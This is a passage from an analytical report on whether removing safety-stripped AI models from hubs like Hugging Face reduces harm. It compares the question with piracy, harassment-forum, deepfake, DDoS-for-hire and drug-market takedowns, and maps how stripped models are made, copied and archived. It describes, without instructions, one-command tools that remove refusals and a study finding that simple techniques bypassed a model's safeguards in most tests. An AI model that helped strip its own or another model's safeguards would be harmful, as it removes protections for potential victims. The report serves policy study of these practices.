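Security professionals often fall between these groups, because they may need working attack code for legitimate tests. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many of them faced high refusal rates from leading models. Those refusals give them a reason to want a safety-stripped model.

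Vetted-access programmes offer defenders another option. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (February 2026) announced a pilot scheme for defenders alongside stronger safeguards for all users. By August, according to Axios, the company was offering vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer restrictions on security work.

An approved-access programme for defenders is the closest parallel to a legal streaming service. Defenders who have been approved have less reason to spend an evening looking for a deleted file, so a takedown should deter more of them and do them less harm. Criminals cannot use the programme as a substitute unless they pass the vetting. It may also do little for amateur researchers who cannot easily prove what they do, or for companies that need to keep sensitive code on their own machines.

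Anyone with an undemanding task can use a weaker open-weight model as a substitute. Someone who wants to make a sexual deepfake of a classmate does not need the newest image model, so removing only that model would achieve little. A weaker language model may be good enough for writing scam messages but not for finding new flaws in well-defended software. A person trying to make a biological weapon might also settle for a weaker model, perhaps without realising that its advice was worse.

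If a takedown leads a would-be attacker to use a less capable model, it has reduced the danger even though the person never gave up. Piracy differs because a film studio gains nothing when a pirate moves to another site and watches the same film. Counting how many people keep searching for model weights would miss this reduction in danger.

People with the original weights and suitable hardware can also remove a model's refusals themselves, which limits how much friction a hub can create by deleting ready-made derivatives. If a programmer can do this in an afternoon, the takedown delays that programmer by an afternoon at most, however thoroughly the hub removes other people's copies. Free tools such as Heretic have shortened the possible delay for less skilled users too, though they still have to choose a suitable model and get it running. Removing refusals also adds no knowledge that the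 model lacked.

The remaining alternative is to do without AI. An experienced hacker already has tools and contacts, and someone who is good at photo editing can fake an image by hand. Losing a model may only slow them down. A beginner would first have to learn the skills or pay someone who has them, and a lone extremist may be unable to do either.

Takedowns can fairly easily deter a person who could do nearly as well with another tool, but deterring them prevents little harm. People with the worst alternatives get the most uplift from the weights, so they have the strongest reason to keep looking. Friction can still stop those who lack the skill to find or use the weights.

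## What happens when a takedown hits people who are strongly motivated?

Most people in the piracy and censorship studies wanted entertainment. People who join a harassment forum, share sexual deepfakes, pay to knock a website offline or buy drugs online want things that few legal services offer, and many accept some legal risk to get them. They are probably more like people who seek hazardous weights. But researchers have not measured these users' motivation directly, only how active they were and whether they came back after a takedown.

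### Kiwi Farms

Members of the forum Kiwi Farms gather personal information about people and harass them. In August 2022, an activist they had targeted started a Twitter campaign asking technology companies to stop serving the forum. Cloudflare, which protected the site from attacks meant to overload it, dropped it on 3 September, and its replacement, DDoS-Guard, did the same two days later. By 18 September, none of the forum's addresses worked. It returned on 27 September, went offline for another week in late October when a company that carries internet traffic blocked it, and then stayed online with brief interruptions.

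Researchers at the University of Cambridge tracked these events using the forum's posts, its Telegram channels, and estimates of web traffic. At the end of 2022, posts, active users and visits were all about half their earlier levels. Visits had jumped for a few days when Cloudflare withdrew, because the publicity made people curious. Much of the discussion moved to Telegram during the shutdowns and returned when the forum was back online. Activity on the main rival forum did not change significantly, so few members seem to have gone there.

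The researchers divided the 57,589 people who had posted before 3 September into core and casual users. Core users were the most active 9%, who had written about 80% of the posts, and the rest were casual users. About 49% of the core users posted again before the end of the year, compared with 13% of the casual users.

87% of casual users left, but the takedown probably didn't cause most of those departures. The 57,589 people seem to include anyone who had posted over many years, since the core users who stayed had been posting for three and a half years on average. Many casual users had probably left long before 2022. The number of people active on a typical day fell by roughly 30 to 50%, which is a better measure of what the forum lost.

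Users who stayed posted nearly as often as before. Core users went from about 3.5 posts a day to 3, and casual users stayed at about 2. The forum became quieter because other users left.

About 1,500 new people also joined after Cloudflare withdrew, but the publicity did not increase recruitment overall. The forum gained about 100 new posters a week from then until the end of the year, down from about 250 a week in July and August. The publicity may have attracted angrier people than usual. Software that rates the tone of posts at first gave the newcomers' posts much higher toxicity scores than those of existing members, though the difference faded over the following weeks.

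Kiwi Farms survived largely because its owner was technically capable and persistent. The owner changed suppliers repeatedly, built new protection against attacks and moved the forum to their own hosting company. The campaigners lost interest much sooner, posting nearly 900 tweets on the busiest day in August and almost none a few weeks later. After the study ended, the forum at one point regained its old level of activity, then spent part of 2023 mainly on the dark web, which people reach through anonymising software. The study had no data on harassment itself, so it is unclear whether halving the posts meant fewer victims.

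### Deepfake forums after MrDeepfakes closed

MrDeepfakes, one of the largest websites for non-consensual sexual deepfakes, closed on 5 May 2025 after a company it relied on withdrew its service. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish such images and requires platforms to remove them on request. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied the effect on three other sites over the next 23 weeks. They name only 4chan, a large anonymous forum, to avoid sending visitors to the other two.

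The law and the closure came so close together that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro treated them as one event. A simple comparison of before and after would have been misleading, because activity on these sites is always changing. They used a method called synthetic control, which estimates what would have happened without the event by combining other sections of the same site that the event should not have affected:

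expected posts in the deepfake section = *w*₁ × posts in section 1 + *w*₂ × posts in section 2 + …

The weights (*w*₁, *w*₂, ...) cannot be negative and add up to 1. The researchers choose the weights that make the combination match the deepfake section as closely as possible before the event, then keep them fixed. Suppose the best match is 60% of one section and 40% of another. If those sections have 1,000 and 1,500 posts a week after the event, the expected figure for the deepfake section is 0.6 × 1,000 + 0.4 × 1,500 = 1,200. If it actually has 1,900, the estimated effect is 700 posts a week.

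To see whether chance could explain the gap, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro repeated the calculation for the other sections, treating each in turn as the one the event had affected. On one unnamed forum, the deepfake section departed from its expected path more sharply than any of the 26 others. If the event had had no effect, the deepfake section would have had a 1 in 27 chance, or about 4%, of ranking first. It averaged 737 more posts a week than expected and 111 more newly active contributors, meaning people who had not posted there in the previous two months.

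The results from the other two sites are weaker. On the second unnamed site, the section for AI-generated images gained about 103 posts and 11 contributors a week, but that section is not limited to images of real people. The sections for fakes and for celebrities showed no significant change. On 4chan, the relevant section gained about 3,294 posts a week, but with only ten sections to compare, it had a 10% probability of ranking first by chance. The site had also been offline for 11 days in late April, which makes the comparison less reliable.

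The bigger problem is timing, because on the forum that gained 737 posts a week, the rise began in mid-March, about six weeks before the House vote. Users could hardly have foreseen then that MrDeepfakes would lose a supplier in May. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that people may have anticipated the law, or reacted to a British deadline of 16 March for websites to assess their illegal content. When they moved the start of the event to that date, the average gap was similar, at 763 posts. This confirms that the section was growing unusually fast but does not show why.

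Better or more popular AI image tools could also explain the rise, since they would increase posts in the deepfake section without affecting the sections used for comparison. Other things were changing too. For example, Civitai was tightening its rules, which led to its ban on models of real people.

The rise was also probably too large for MrDeepfakes users to account for all of it. Over about seven years, that site had 48,734 posts from 1,880 contributors, or about 134 posts a week. The other forum's weekly posts rose by more than five times that average, and it had more than 2,500 extra newly active contributors over the 23 weeks, although some people may be counted twice. MrDeepfakes was probably busier in its last years than its average suggests, and some of its silent visitors may have started posting elsewhere, but much of the growth probably still came from other people.

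Growth on the sites that remained does not measure the net change either, because it leaves out what disappeared with MrDeepfakes and what moved to private groups and sites outside the study. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also found no evidence of takedowns on the three sites they studied. The study is good evidence that closing one site, even with a new law on the way, did not stop people using others that nobody was policing. It provides little evidence about what would happen if all the main sites removed the material at once. In Britain, blocking The Pirate Bay alone did much less than blocking dozens of sites together.

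### Services that sell attacks on websites

A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack floods a website or a home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Customers of DDoS-for-hire services pay about $10 to $20 a month to launch these attacks and need no technical skill. Police have repeatedly seized the services' web addresses, and researchers can count the attacks that follow. Attack counts track actual harm much more closely than counts of visits or posts do, which makes DDoS-for-hire unusually useful for studying enforcement.

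On 14 December 2022, the FBI seized 49 web addresses belonging to 48 of the largest DDoS-for-hire services. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) compared web traffic with four separate records of attacks. It found that 25 services returned at new addresses, half of them within 19 hours, and 23 never came back. The new addresses drew 80–90% fewer visits than the old ones. Attacks worldwide fell by 20–40%, but recovered within about six weeks. Attacks often dip around Christmas, so the seizures may have caused only part of this drop.

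Attacks recovered but visits did not, partly because the visit counts cover only the seized services and their replacements. Two major services that together claimed more than half of all attacks survived the seizures, and new small services appeared. Vu and colleagues conclude that cutting supply may not be enough while demand persists. A hub that counted only downloads of the models it had removed could similarly overestimate the effect of removal, because users might have switched to other copies.

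In May 2023, police seized 13 more addresses belonging to 11 services, nine of which had already lost an address in December. All 11 returned, half of them within 42 hours, and the number of attacks did not clearly change. The operators who were willing to quit had probably done so after the earlier seizures. The sample is small, but repeated takedowns may achieve less each time because the remaining suppliers are more committed and better prepared.

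Most customers seem to have had little skill. Only about 2% of visits to the seized addresses came through public proxies or VPNs that hid the visitor's location, and none came through Tor, the best-known anonymising network. About a quarter of visitors tried more than one of the seized services, so they already knew of alternatives, though Vu and colleagues identified visitors by internet address, which is only a rough guide to individuals. Still, many unskilled people evidently found another service or had one in reserve, since attacks could not otherwise have recovered so quickly.

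Earlier operations had somewhat longer effects. In December 2018, the FBI seized 15 web addresses and announced three arrests. Collier, Thomas and colleagues found in *Booting the Booters* (2019) that attacks fell by a third for at least ten weeks, though Vu and colleagues later put the recovery time at about six weeks. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) reports that one seized service moved to an address it had registered six months earlier. Three days after the seizure, that address was among the world's million most popular websites.

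In October 2016, HackForums, a large hacking forum, closed the section where DDoS-for-hire services advertised. The longest fall in attacks followed, lasting 13 weeks according to Collier and colleagues. Police had arrested several people connected with these services in the weeks before the closure, so the arrests may explain part of the fall. But it would make sense if losing a directory of sellers hindered inexperienced customers more than losing one seller.

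Scaring customers also seems to have worked, at little cost. From December 2017 to June 2018, British police bought Google advertisements warning people in the UK who searched for these services that DDoS attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for about six months while attacks elsewhere continued to rise, but the effect vanished soon after the advertisements ended. Many customers had wrongly believed that the services were legal, so the warning was new information to them.

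### Drug markets on the dark web

Buyers on dark-web drug markets are already willing to put up with some friction, since they have to install Tor and pay in a cryptocurrency (usually Bitcoin in the years researchers have studied). Most large markets required buyers to leave reviews, so Soska and Christin (2015), in *Measuring the Longitudinal Evolution of the Online Anonymous Marketplace Ecosystem*, estimated sales by counting reviews and matching each one to the advertised price.

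Silk Road, the first successful anonymous online market, was selling about $300,000 worth of goods a day in 2013. US authorities closed it in early October and arrested its operator. By late January 2014, other markets together were selling far more than Silk Road had before it closed. Soska and Christin's data has a gap around the closure, so they cannot tell how far sales fell at first, but the trade recovered in less than four months.

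In November 2014, police in Europe and the United States closed several online drug markets at once in Operation Onymous, including Silk Road's main successor. Within weeks, total sales had recovered to more than half their earlier level. *Do police crackdowns disrupt drug cryptomarkets?* (Décary-Hétu and Giommoni, 2017) found that the operation's effects lasted less than two months. Many dealers retired, but prices did not rise, which suggests that the remaining dealers could supply most of the buyers who still wanted drugs.

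When a dark web market closed, the users who moved to another had traded more than those who did not, according to *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (2019), which examined closures by both police and dishonest operators. Those who moved tended to choose the largest remaining market and the one that already shared the most users with the market they had lost. Less active users may well have given up, but losing them reduced sales proportionally less than it reduced the number of users.

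Décary-Hétu and Giommoni also cite a 2014 finding by Décary-Hétu about the organised groups that copy new films, games and software and release them for others to share. Large international police operations had not significantly changed the number of active groups or the number of files they released. So the people who supply pirated files may be much harder to deter than the people who watch them. The programmers who strip and upload AI models have a similar role, although many of them may be less organised and less committed than release groups.

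### What enforcement removed, and for how long

| Event | What fell | How long it lasted | Who left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiwi Farms campaign, 2022 | Posts, active users and visits, by about half | At least until the end of 2022, with a full recovery at one point later | About half of core users and most casual users, many of them probably earlier |
| MrDeepfakes closure, 2025 | Everything on that site, while at least two others grew | The site stayed closed | Unknown, because nobody followed its users |
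| DDoS-for-hire seizures, December 2022 | Attacks, by 20–40% | About six weeks at most | 23 of 48 services |
| DDoS-for-hire seizures, May 2023 | No clear fall in attacks | – | None of the 11 services |
| Silk Road closure, 2013 | The dominant market; size of the overall fall unknown | Less than four months | Its operator, whom police arrested |
| Operation Onymous, 2014 | Total sales, which were back above half within weeks | Less than two months | Many dealers, and probably the less active users |

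The objection is right that committed people mostly carried on. Where researchers could distinguish users by how active they were, the most active were the most likely to stay or move elsewhere. But a substantial minority stopped. Half of Kiwi Farms' core users did, as did nearly half of the DDoS-for-hire services seized in December 2022. Even people heavily invested in an activity can decide it has become too risky or too much trouble.

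How much it helps when casual users leave depends on who does the harm. On Kiwi Farms, 9% of users wrote 80% of the posts, so losing most of the other users would have left much of the activity in place. But losing only casual users could prevent a lot of deepfake abuse, because a single image can do serious harm.

### A community and a file

A forum needs its members to keep coming back, and when half of them leave, it becomes less interesting for the rest. A DDoS customer needs a working service for each attack, and a drug buyer needs a working market for each purchase. Even a short interruption therefore prevents some harm permanently. In one of the records Vu and colleagues used, weekly attacks fell from about 45,000 to 25,000. If that difference had lasted for the full six weeks, there would have been 120,000 fewer attacks, despite the later recovery.

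Someone who wants model weights needs to download them only once, and closing the site afterward doesn't affect their copy. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people have already downloaded a model and another 50 look for it each week. If the model disappears for six weeks, the 1,000 keep their copies and 300 people look for it while it is missing. If 100 of those 300 give up for good and the other 200 return when the model reappears, the takedown has stopped 100 people and delayed 200. A forum with 1,000 weekly visitors would lose 6,000 visits if it closed for the same period.

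Timing therefore matters much more for a file than for a forum. A takedown can shrink a forum at any point, because a forum like Kiwi Farms has to stay online to keep its members. A takedown of weights is most useful before many people have downloaded them. Even a brief reappearance can undo much of the benefit, because everyone who downloads the file in that time can keep it.

In some ways, a file is easier to suppress than a community. The owner of Kiwi Farms worked for months to restore it, and members followed announcements on Telegram to find out where it had gone. DDoS-for-hire operators had paying customers to win back, and some had bought spare addresses in advance. By contrast, the uploader of a removed model may earn nothing from it and not bother to repost it, and a stranger who finds a dead link may have no way to learn of another copy.

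Arresting the operator of a forum or a market can end that site, as it did with Silk Road, but anyone with a copy of a model can put it back online, even if they never met the original uploader. So a removed model is harder to eliminate than a forum, although it is less likely to return in an organised way.

Kiwi Farms is the weakest guide to how people seeking weights would behave. Its members wanted an audience and one another's company, and running a model requires neither. Its core users were also defined by how much they had posted, which, like heavy piracy, is a poor measure of determination.

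Deepfake forums are much closer in subject, but many of their users never handle a model themselves. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from the 4chan section, 86% asked someone else to make a deepfake. Removing a model from a hub would affect these requesters only if it stopped the people who make the images for them, and those people may already have copies of the model.

DDoS-for-hire services are more like a website that runs a model for its customers than like a file of weights. Closing such a website would interrupt every customer, including those who had used it for years. But DDoS customers depend on operators much as people who can't prepare safety-stripped models themselves depend on those who can. Vu and colleagues argue that turning DDoS attacks from a mass market into a problem of skilled individuals would be a significant success, and those who defend model takedowns want much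 the same result. The evidence from DDoS-for-hire suggests that enforcement can move the market in that direction for a while, but that new suppliers soon appear if customers are still looking for them.

Buyers on dark-web drug markets, like Instagram users in China, learned to use unfamiliar software to get what they wanted. Some people without specialist skills could therefore still get dangerous models if those models moved to the dark web. Yet Silk Road accounted for much less than 1% of the illegal drug trade. Most drug buyers never used it, probably because they already knew a dealer. Someone seeking hazardous weights may have no equally convenient supplier, which would give them more reason than most drug buyers to learn the software.

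People who share models can also form communities where they request particular models, recommend versions and help one another run them. If a hub removes a file but leaves the community in place, its members can tell newcomers where to find another copy. Closing the community would make that help harder to find, but it could also scatter members into private channels where misuse is harder to see.

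## What happens to copies, modified versions and visibility when a hub removes a model?

In May 2025, people who shared image models on Civitai learned that the hub was about to ban models of real people, and some organised to save the files. Their effort is the most direct evidence of what survives when a hub removes many models.

### The Civitai ban

Most of the banned models were adapters, small files that teach an image generator to draw one particular person. An adapter only works with a compatible generator. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found that someone with a powerful home computer can make an adapter in about 15 minutes from as few as 20 pictures. Before the ban, the researchers counted almost 35,000 models of real people, mostly on Civitai, with a total of about 15 million downloads. In a sample of 2,000 models, 96% depicted women.

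Payment companies had pressed Civitai to change its rules, but the site presented the ban mainly as a matter of complying with regulations (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025, *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*). According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, users began planning an archive over the chat service Discord as soon as Civitai indicated that its rules would change. They sped up after the official announcement gave uploaders "a short period of time" before the models disappeared. They copied models to Hugging Face and shared software that could upload them in batches.

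Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models. Wagner and Cetinic gave 404 Media a list of them, and in July its reporter looked for them on a website where the archivists had indexed their copies. More than 5,000 of the deleted models were on Hugging Face.

That is about a tenth of what Civitai deleted. The true share was probably higher, because the archivists were still uploading and 404 Media does not say how much of the list it checked. Private copies must still have been far more common than public ones. The models that Hawkins and colleagues counted were downloaded about 430 times each on average, so somebody probably still had a copy of nearly every deleted model. But other people can't use a private copy until its owner shares it, and for most of the deleted models there is no sign that anyone had uploaded a copy to Hugging Face within two months.

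This weakens the objection's final assumption, that people will find a copy because copies survive. The size of the effect depends on which models came back. The archivists probably saved the most popular ones first, in which case a tenth of the models could have met much more than a tenth of the demand.

Saved adapters also become outdated, because each works only with certain image generators. When people move to a better generator, someone has to train a new adapter for it. Anyone with 20 pictures and a good graphics card can do that easily, but a person who could only download a finished file would have to find someone else to do it.

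### What Hugging Face did about the re-uploads

More than a week after 404 Media's report, the models were still up, according to *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, an article by the AI news site Transformer. Transformer sent Hugging Face the addresses of the models it had reviewed, and by 24 July the company had removed some of them. It had not banned the few accounts that had uploaded much of the material, and those accounts still offered many other models for making sexual deepfakes. Hugging Face told Transformer that its team was always working to identify content that broke its guidelines, and asked people to report any they found.

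Those guidelines already prohibited sexual content made without consent, but enforcement still seemed weak a year later. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a European watchdog's tests, in which seven of nine leading image tools on the site complied with a plain request to undress a woman.

So the re-uploads survived on a site that left up even some of the models that journalists reported to it. Many would have been easy to detect. Wagner and Cetinic's list included the identifier that Civitai computed from each file, and Hugging Face could have used these identifiers to find every exact copy. Compressing a file would have changed its identifier, but adapters are already small, so the archivists had little need to compress them. An uploader who knew about the check could still have evaded it by making some other trivial change to the file.

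The Civitai case is therefore good evidence that some models move to another hub when only one hub bans them. It is much weaker evidence of what would happen if the next hub enforced the same ban.

### Archives and mirrors

*Monet*, the study of image models tailored for harmful services, covers 23,947 models on eight hubs up to May 2026. Most are for sexual images, but many copy protected characters. One hub is an archive that indexes models from other sites, including models that those sites have removed. It listed 8,318 of the harmful models, and 997 of those had disappeared from Civitai but were still available through the archive.

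Those 997 models are 12% of what the archive listed, which is not the share of removed models that survive. For that, the researchers would have needed a full list of what Civitai had removed, including models that nobody saved. The 404 Media figure is rougher, but it is based on such a list.

The archive grew sharply on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its content rules. It held 62% of all the harmful models dated to that month, and about four-fifths of those had arrived from Civitai on that one day. The number of new harmful models on Civitai barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May, so people seem to have been making backups more than leaving, although *Monet* describes this as a mass migration. Because so many models arrived in one day, a few people may also have imported them in bulk.

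About a quarter of the archive's harmful entries linked to files on Hugging Face, 3,820 files in all, which only 424 accounts had uploaded. Hugging Face could therefore disable many of the archive's links by acting against those accounts. A third of the folders containing these files held more than 100 files each, and two folders held the same 9,982 files. Such duplicates would make moderation harder, since removing only one folder would leave the whole set online.

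File-sharing networks avoid this weakness because users store the files themselves. A December 2026 post on PyTorchKR, a Korean forum for machine-learning developers, describes a members-only archive that distributes models this way. The archive rewards members for keeping rare files available, with four times the usual credit for a model that has only one copy left. At the end of November, its public catalogue listed 33 items, including 23 safety-stripped models.

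The Hugging Face pages those files came from were all still online, so the archive is a precaution against removals that haven't happened yet. It is also tiny, and new members need an invitation or an approved application. A determined person might well apply, but someone who is only curious would have little reason to while the same files are available on Hugging Face. If Hugging Face removed them, the archive would matter more because it would already have copies.

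Some people use a model without downloading it. *Monet* also identified 3,930 harmful image models on the servers of two companies that run models for paying customers. These customers will notice a model's removal from a hub only if the company also drops it.

### The October 2026 removal

Hugging Face's removal of the GLM-5.3 derivative advertised for cyberattacks probably had almost no effect on people looking for such a model. The uploader's other safety-stripped GLM-5.3 was still available to anyone who accepted its conditions. Stokel-Walker found that the uploader had updated one of several other unrestricted models within days of the article's publication in November. Another account offered a GLM-5.3 derivative "built for offensive cybersecurity", which its creators said they had tested on writing ransomware. In July, the site had hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had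 their safeguards removed.

Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and left the others. Its policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model that simply no longer refuses requests may not meet that description, even if it would help with all three. The removed model was an easy case because of how its uploader advertised it, and another uploader could avoid removal by choosing a blander name.

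The original GLM-5.3 is another substitute. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that the model can build complete cyberattacks on its own and that simple techniques bypassed its safeguards in 64–100% of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with the model's developer. But if their findings are even roughly right, someone who could not find a safety-stripped version could often use the original instead. Deleting every derivative would then add less friction than it would for a model with stronger safeguards.

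### Who makes the copies

More people usually work on a language model than on a face adapter, since the person who removes its safeguards is often not the one who compresses it. 10a Labs mapped this process on Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026. It collected 17,727 possible matches by searching for keywords and checking the pages of known makers, then used OpenAI's GPT-5 to classify them.

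The result was 3,471 original safety-stripped models and 8,164 compressed copies, an average of 2.4 copies per original. The accounts that made the originals and those that compressed models were mostly separate groups of about a thousand each. Only 24% of the makers also compressed models, and 61% of the makers had published just one original.

Repackaging was far more concentrated. Three accounts produced 52% of the compressed copies, and the largest had made 2,905. That account describes itself as a team, works semi-automatically and takes public requests for models to compress. The smallest of the three belongs to a student who claims to be part of the same team, and these two accounts together made 40% of the compressed copies.

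The copies, which average 2.4 per original, are also unevenly distributed. Other people had made about 1,800 copies of one maker's 192 models, an average of more than nine each. Without that maker, the overall average falls to about 1.9, and many originals may have no compressed copy. 10a Labs counts pages on the hub rather than distinct models, so some of the copies are the same model in several formats.

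These numbers make it possible to compare what a hub would achieve by removing different accounts.

| Accounts removed | What would disappear | What would stay up |
|---|---|---|
| The most-copied maker | 192 originals | About 1,800 compressed copies of them |
| All makers with only one model, about 640 accounts | About 640 originals | The compressed copies that others had made |
| The three largest repackagers | About 4,200 compressed copies | The originals and about 3,960 other copies |

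Acting against makers would be slow and leave most of the usable files in place. Acting against three repackagers would remove half of them at once, which is why 10a Labs calls repackaging the narrowest point in the supply chain. But it could also do a lot of collateral damage, because the student's account holds more than 26,000 models and only 364 of them appear in the count of compressed safety-stripped copies.

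The benefit might not last either. Compressing a model is routine work that software can largely automate, so another account could redo it. The three repackagers dominate because they have the equipment and already do this regularly, and others may see no need to duplicate their work. How quickly someone would replace them is unknown.

10a Labs concludes that removing makers' original models does not meaningfully reduce availability, because copies remain. That is reasonable as things stand, but all 8,164 copies were also on Hugging Face and would remain only if it left them up. Many can be identified by their names or descriptions, which is how 10a Labs found them. Hugging Face cannot remove copies on other sites or on people's own disks, which the study did not count.

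### An account that disappeared

One of the three large repackagers has since disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its 936 compressed copies. This could have been a useful test of what happens when a hub loses a major supplier, but 10a Labs writes only that the copies "continue to persist" elsewhere, without saying how many it found or where.

The claim is plausible, since anyone who had downloaded a copy could have uploaded it again, and other repackagers may have compressed the same models. But the average of 2.4 copies does not show this, because the copies are unevenly spread. Some of the 936 may have been the only compressed version of a little-known model. A researcher could settle this by searching the hub and elsewhere for each model on the list, then repeating the search a few months later. It would also help to know whether the hub banned the account or its owner left, which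 10a Labs does not specify.

Until someone does this, it is best to treat the persistence of these copies as likely but unmeasured. The Civitai case is a reason for caution because most of the models deleted there had no known public copy two months later, even though volunteers had prepared for the ban.

### When stripping a model became easier

Nobody has measured how much a removal slows new derivatives. The closest thing to an experiment is the late-2025 release of the free one-command tool for stripping safeguards, which made derivatives easier to produce rather than harder. Makers published an average of about 89 new safety-stripped models a month in the 22 months before the release, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. The number of accounts that had ever published one rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

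The tool also seems to have kept people interested. About half of its users published more than one model, compared with 25–31% of those who had retrained models to comply.

However, other causes besides the tool, such as better base models or growing demand, probably contributed to the increase. 10a Labs attributes 54% of the originals from early 2026 to the tool, which would be about 180 of the 338 a month. That leaves more than 150 a month from other or unidentified methods, well above the earlier total of 89. Some of those may also have been made with the tool, because the pages for many originals don't identify the method.

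10a Labs' data collection may also exaggerate the rise. It searched at the end of the period and dated each model by its publication date. The count therefore omits models that had disappeared by then, and older models had had more time to disappear. Some people also label their models with the tool's name, which makes those models easier to find in a keyword search than unlabeled ones. Neither problem seems large enough to produce a nearly fourfold increase by itself, but the true increase could be noticeably smaller.

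GPT-5 may also have misclassified some models, and 10a Labs did not have people check a sample. *Monet* reports that when people checked a sample of 500 image models, GPT-5 had classified 90% correctly. A similar error rate for language models would not change the broad findings, but it would matter more for close judgements, such as whether somebody had designed an application to be malicious.

If the tool did cause much of the increase, many people must have been willing to make these models but not to learn the older methods. In the threshold model, they were just below the point at which the effort seemed worthwhile. This supports the reply's claim that some suppliers have weak motives, and it suggests that the right obstacles could make them stop.

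A deletion is a much smaller obstacle than the one the tool removed, though. The tool saved people from acquiring specialist knowledge, which might have taken weeks, whereas a maker whose model is deleted loses a few minutes and is annoyed. The tool also remains as easy to use as before, so a hub can only discourage people from sharing what they make. Makers who want recognition might stop if their uploads kept disappearing, but others might enjoy the fight. Those with paying customers also have a good reason to come back. *Monet* describes one group of 668 linked image models whose makers advertised 914 completed commissions.

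More uploads may not mean more danger, because a person who wants a safety-stripped model needs only one good one, and makers had already published almost 2,000 before the tool appeared. For the most dangerous models, a more useful measure would be how long it takes for a compressed, safety-stripped version to appear after a capable new model is released. A delay of several weeks could give defenders time to fix security flaws. 10a Labs does not report that delay, so its data can't be used to tell whether removals lengthen it.

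### Easy installation and search rankings

10a Labs also searched the code-sharing site GitHub for applications built on these models and found 1,643, of which GPT-5 classified 25% as explicitly malicious. Developers created about 30 a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025.

The growth began in mid-2025, before the stripping tool existed, so the later surge of new models cannot have started it. It coincided with the growth of a separate registry from which people can install a model with a single command. The instructions for 43% of the applications mention this registry, while 14% mention downloading files directly from Hugging Face. One family of models is used in 30% of the applications, which 10a Labs attributes mainly to its default availability in the registry. Only 7% of the applications use models from the maker whose models are the most copied on Hugging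 Face.

The timing is suggestive, but other things changed in 2025 too. For example, AI coding assistants improved, which made every kind of application easier to build. If applications using ordinary models grew just as fast, the rise would have little to do with safety-stripped models, but 10a Labs did not compare the two. The popularity of the default family is slightly better evidence because it does not depend on timing, although a registry is also more likely to offer a model that people already like.

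A randomised experiment on film piracy provides stronger evidence that prominence affects what people choose. In *Do Search Engines Influence Media Piracy?* (2014), Sivan, Smith and Telang had people look for films with a custom search engine. They randomly made either the legal links or the pirate links more prominent for some participants and left the results unchanged for others. People were more likely to choose whichever type of source had been made more prominent. The effect held even among people whose first search suggested they intended to pirate.

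Random assignment rules out the explanation that keener pirates searched differently. Smith and Telang also worked on the British blocking studies, which came from a research programme partly funded by the film industry, so a replication by another team would be valuable. Still, the result supports the reply, because a pirate link further down the page is still easy to reach, yet some people who had set out to pirate decided against it.

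The participants could choose a legal copy of the film they wanted, which limits the comparison with AI models. If a registry removed one safety-stripped model, a developer who wanted one would probably install the next on the list. Lower visibility might then change which model people use but not how many use one. The effect should be larger if the registry removed all such models, since a developer would have to find a file elsewhere and set it up by hand. That would be a small nuisance for an experienced programmer but might stop a beginner.

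### Out of sight on the same hub

A file can still be online but hard to find. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) treats hosting and discovery as separate parts of the system behind sexual deepfakes. Developer platforms such as model hubs host the tools, while search engines, advertisements, app stores and online communities help people find them. Communities are especially important to beginners, who learn from more experienced members. When Reddit banned its main deepfake forum in 2018, many of its members moved to MrDeepfakes, where the teaching continued.

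The models that left Civitai were still online but much harder to find. On Civitai, a model was usually named after the woman it depicted, and anyone could search for that name. The archivists gave their copies on Hugging Face generic names such as "Test model", so searching the site for a celebrity would not find them. *Monet* reports that 80% of the Hugging Face folders it traced through the archive had no description or an empty one.

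A visitor who knew about the archivists' website could easily find a hidden copy by entering the model's name, which brought up sample images and a link. Transformer reported that finding the material "was not difficult". As with changing a DNS setting, the main obstacle is learning the method once, since the website then works for every model it lists. The ban probably deterred people who would have come across these models while browsing Civitai, but did little to stop those who were in the Discord group or knew someone who was.

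Weak evidence suggests that the number of openly advertised models fell. Wagner and Cetinic counted 33,804 adapters that Civitai had labelled as depicting real people in early 2025. *Monet* found only 935 models advertised to depict real people across all eight hubs in its data, which run to May 2026. The counts are not comparable, because *Monet* relied on a few keywords for each type of harm, while Wagner and Cetinic had data on nearly everything on Civitai. But even a crude search would probably have found more than 935 if these models had been as common and as plainly labelled as before.

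Hiding a model from casual visitors also hides it from moderators, because Hugging Face relies heavily on users to report content that breaks its rules, and few people will report a file called "Test model". Only 12% of the folders that *Monet* traced carried the site's label for adult material. However, the archivists' index is public, so moderators can use it too. A reporter used the index and a list of deleted models to find thousands of hidden copies, and Hugging Face could do the same.

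## How much of the danger comes from unskilled people?

Removing or hiding a model mostly deters people who lack the skill to find another copy. This reduces harm only if some of them would have used the model to cause harm, so it matters who gives up as well as how many.

### How to count the harm averted

For each group of people looking for a hazardous model, the harm that friction averts is:

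number of seekers × share that friction stops × chance that someone who gets the weights causes harm they otherwise could not × size of that harm

The total is the sum over all the groups. The chance covers only harm that depends on the weights.

In an invented example, 10,000 unskilled people and 10 capable ones want the same model.

| | Unskilled | Capable |
|---|---|---|
| People looking for the model | 10,000 | 10 |
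| Chance that each causes added harm | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |
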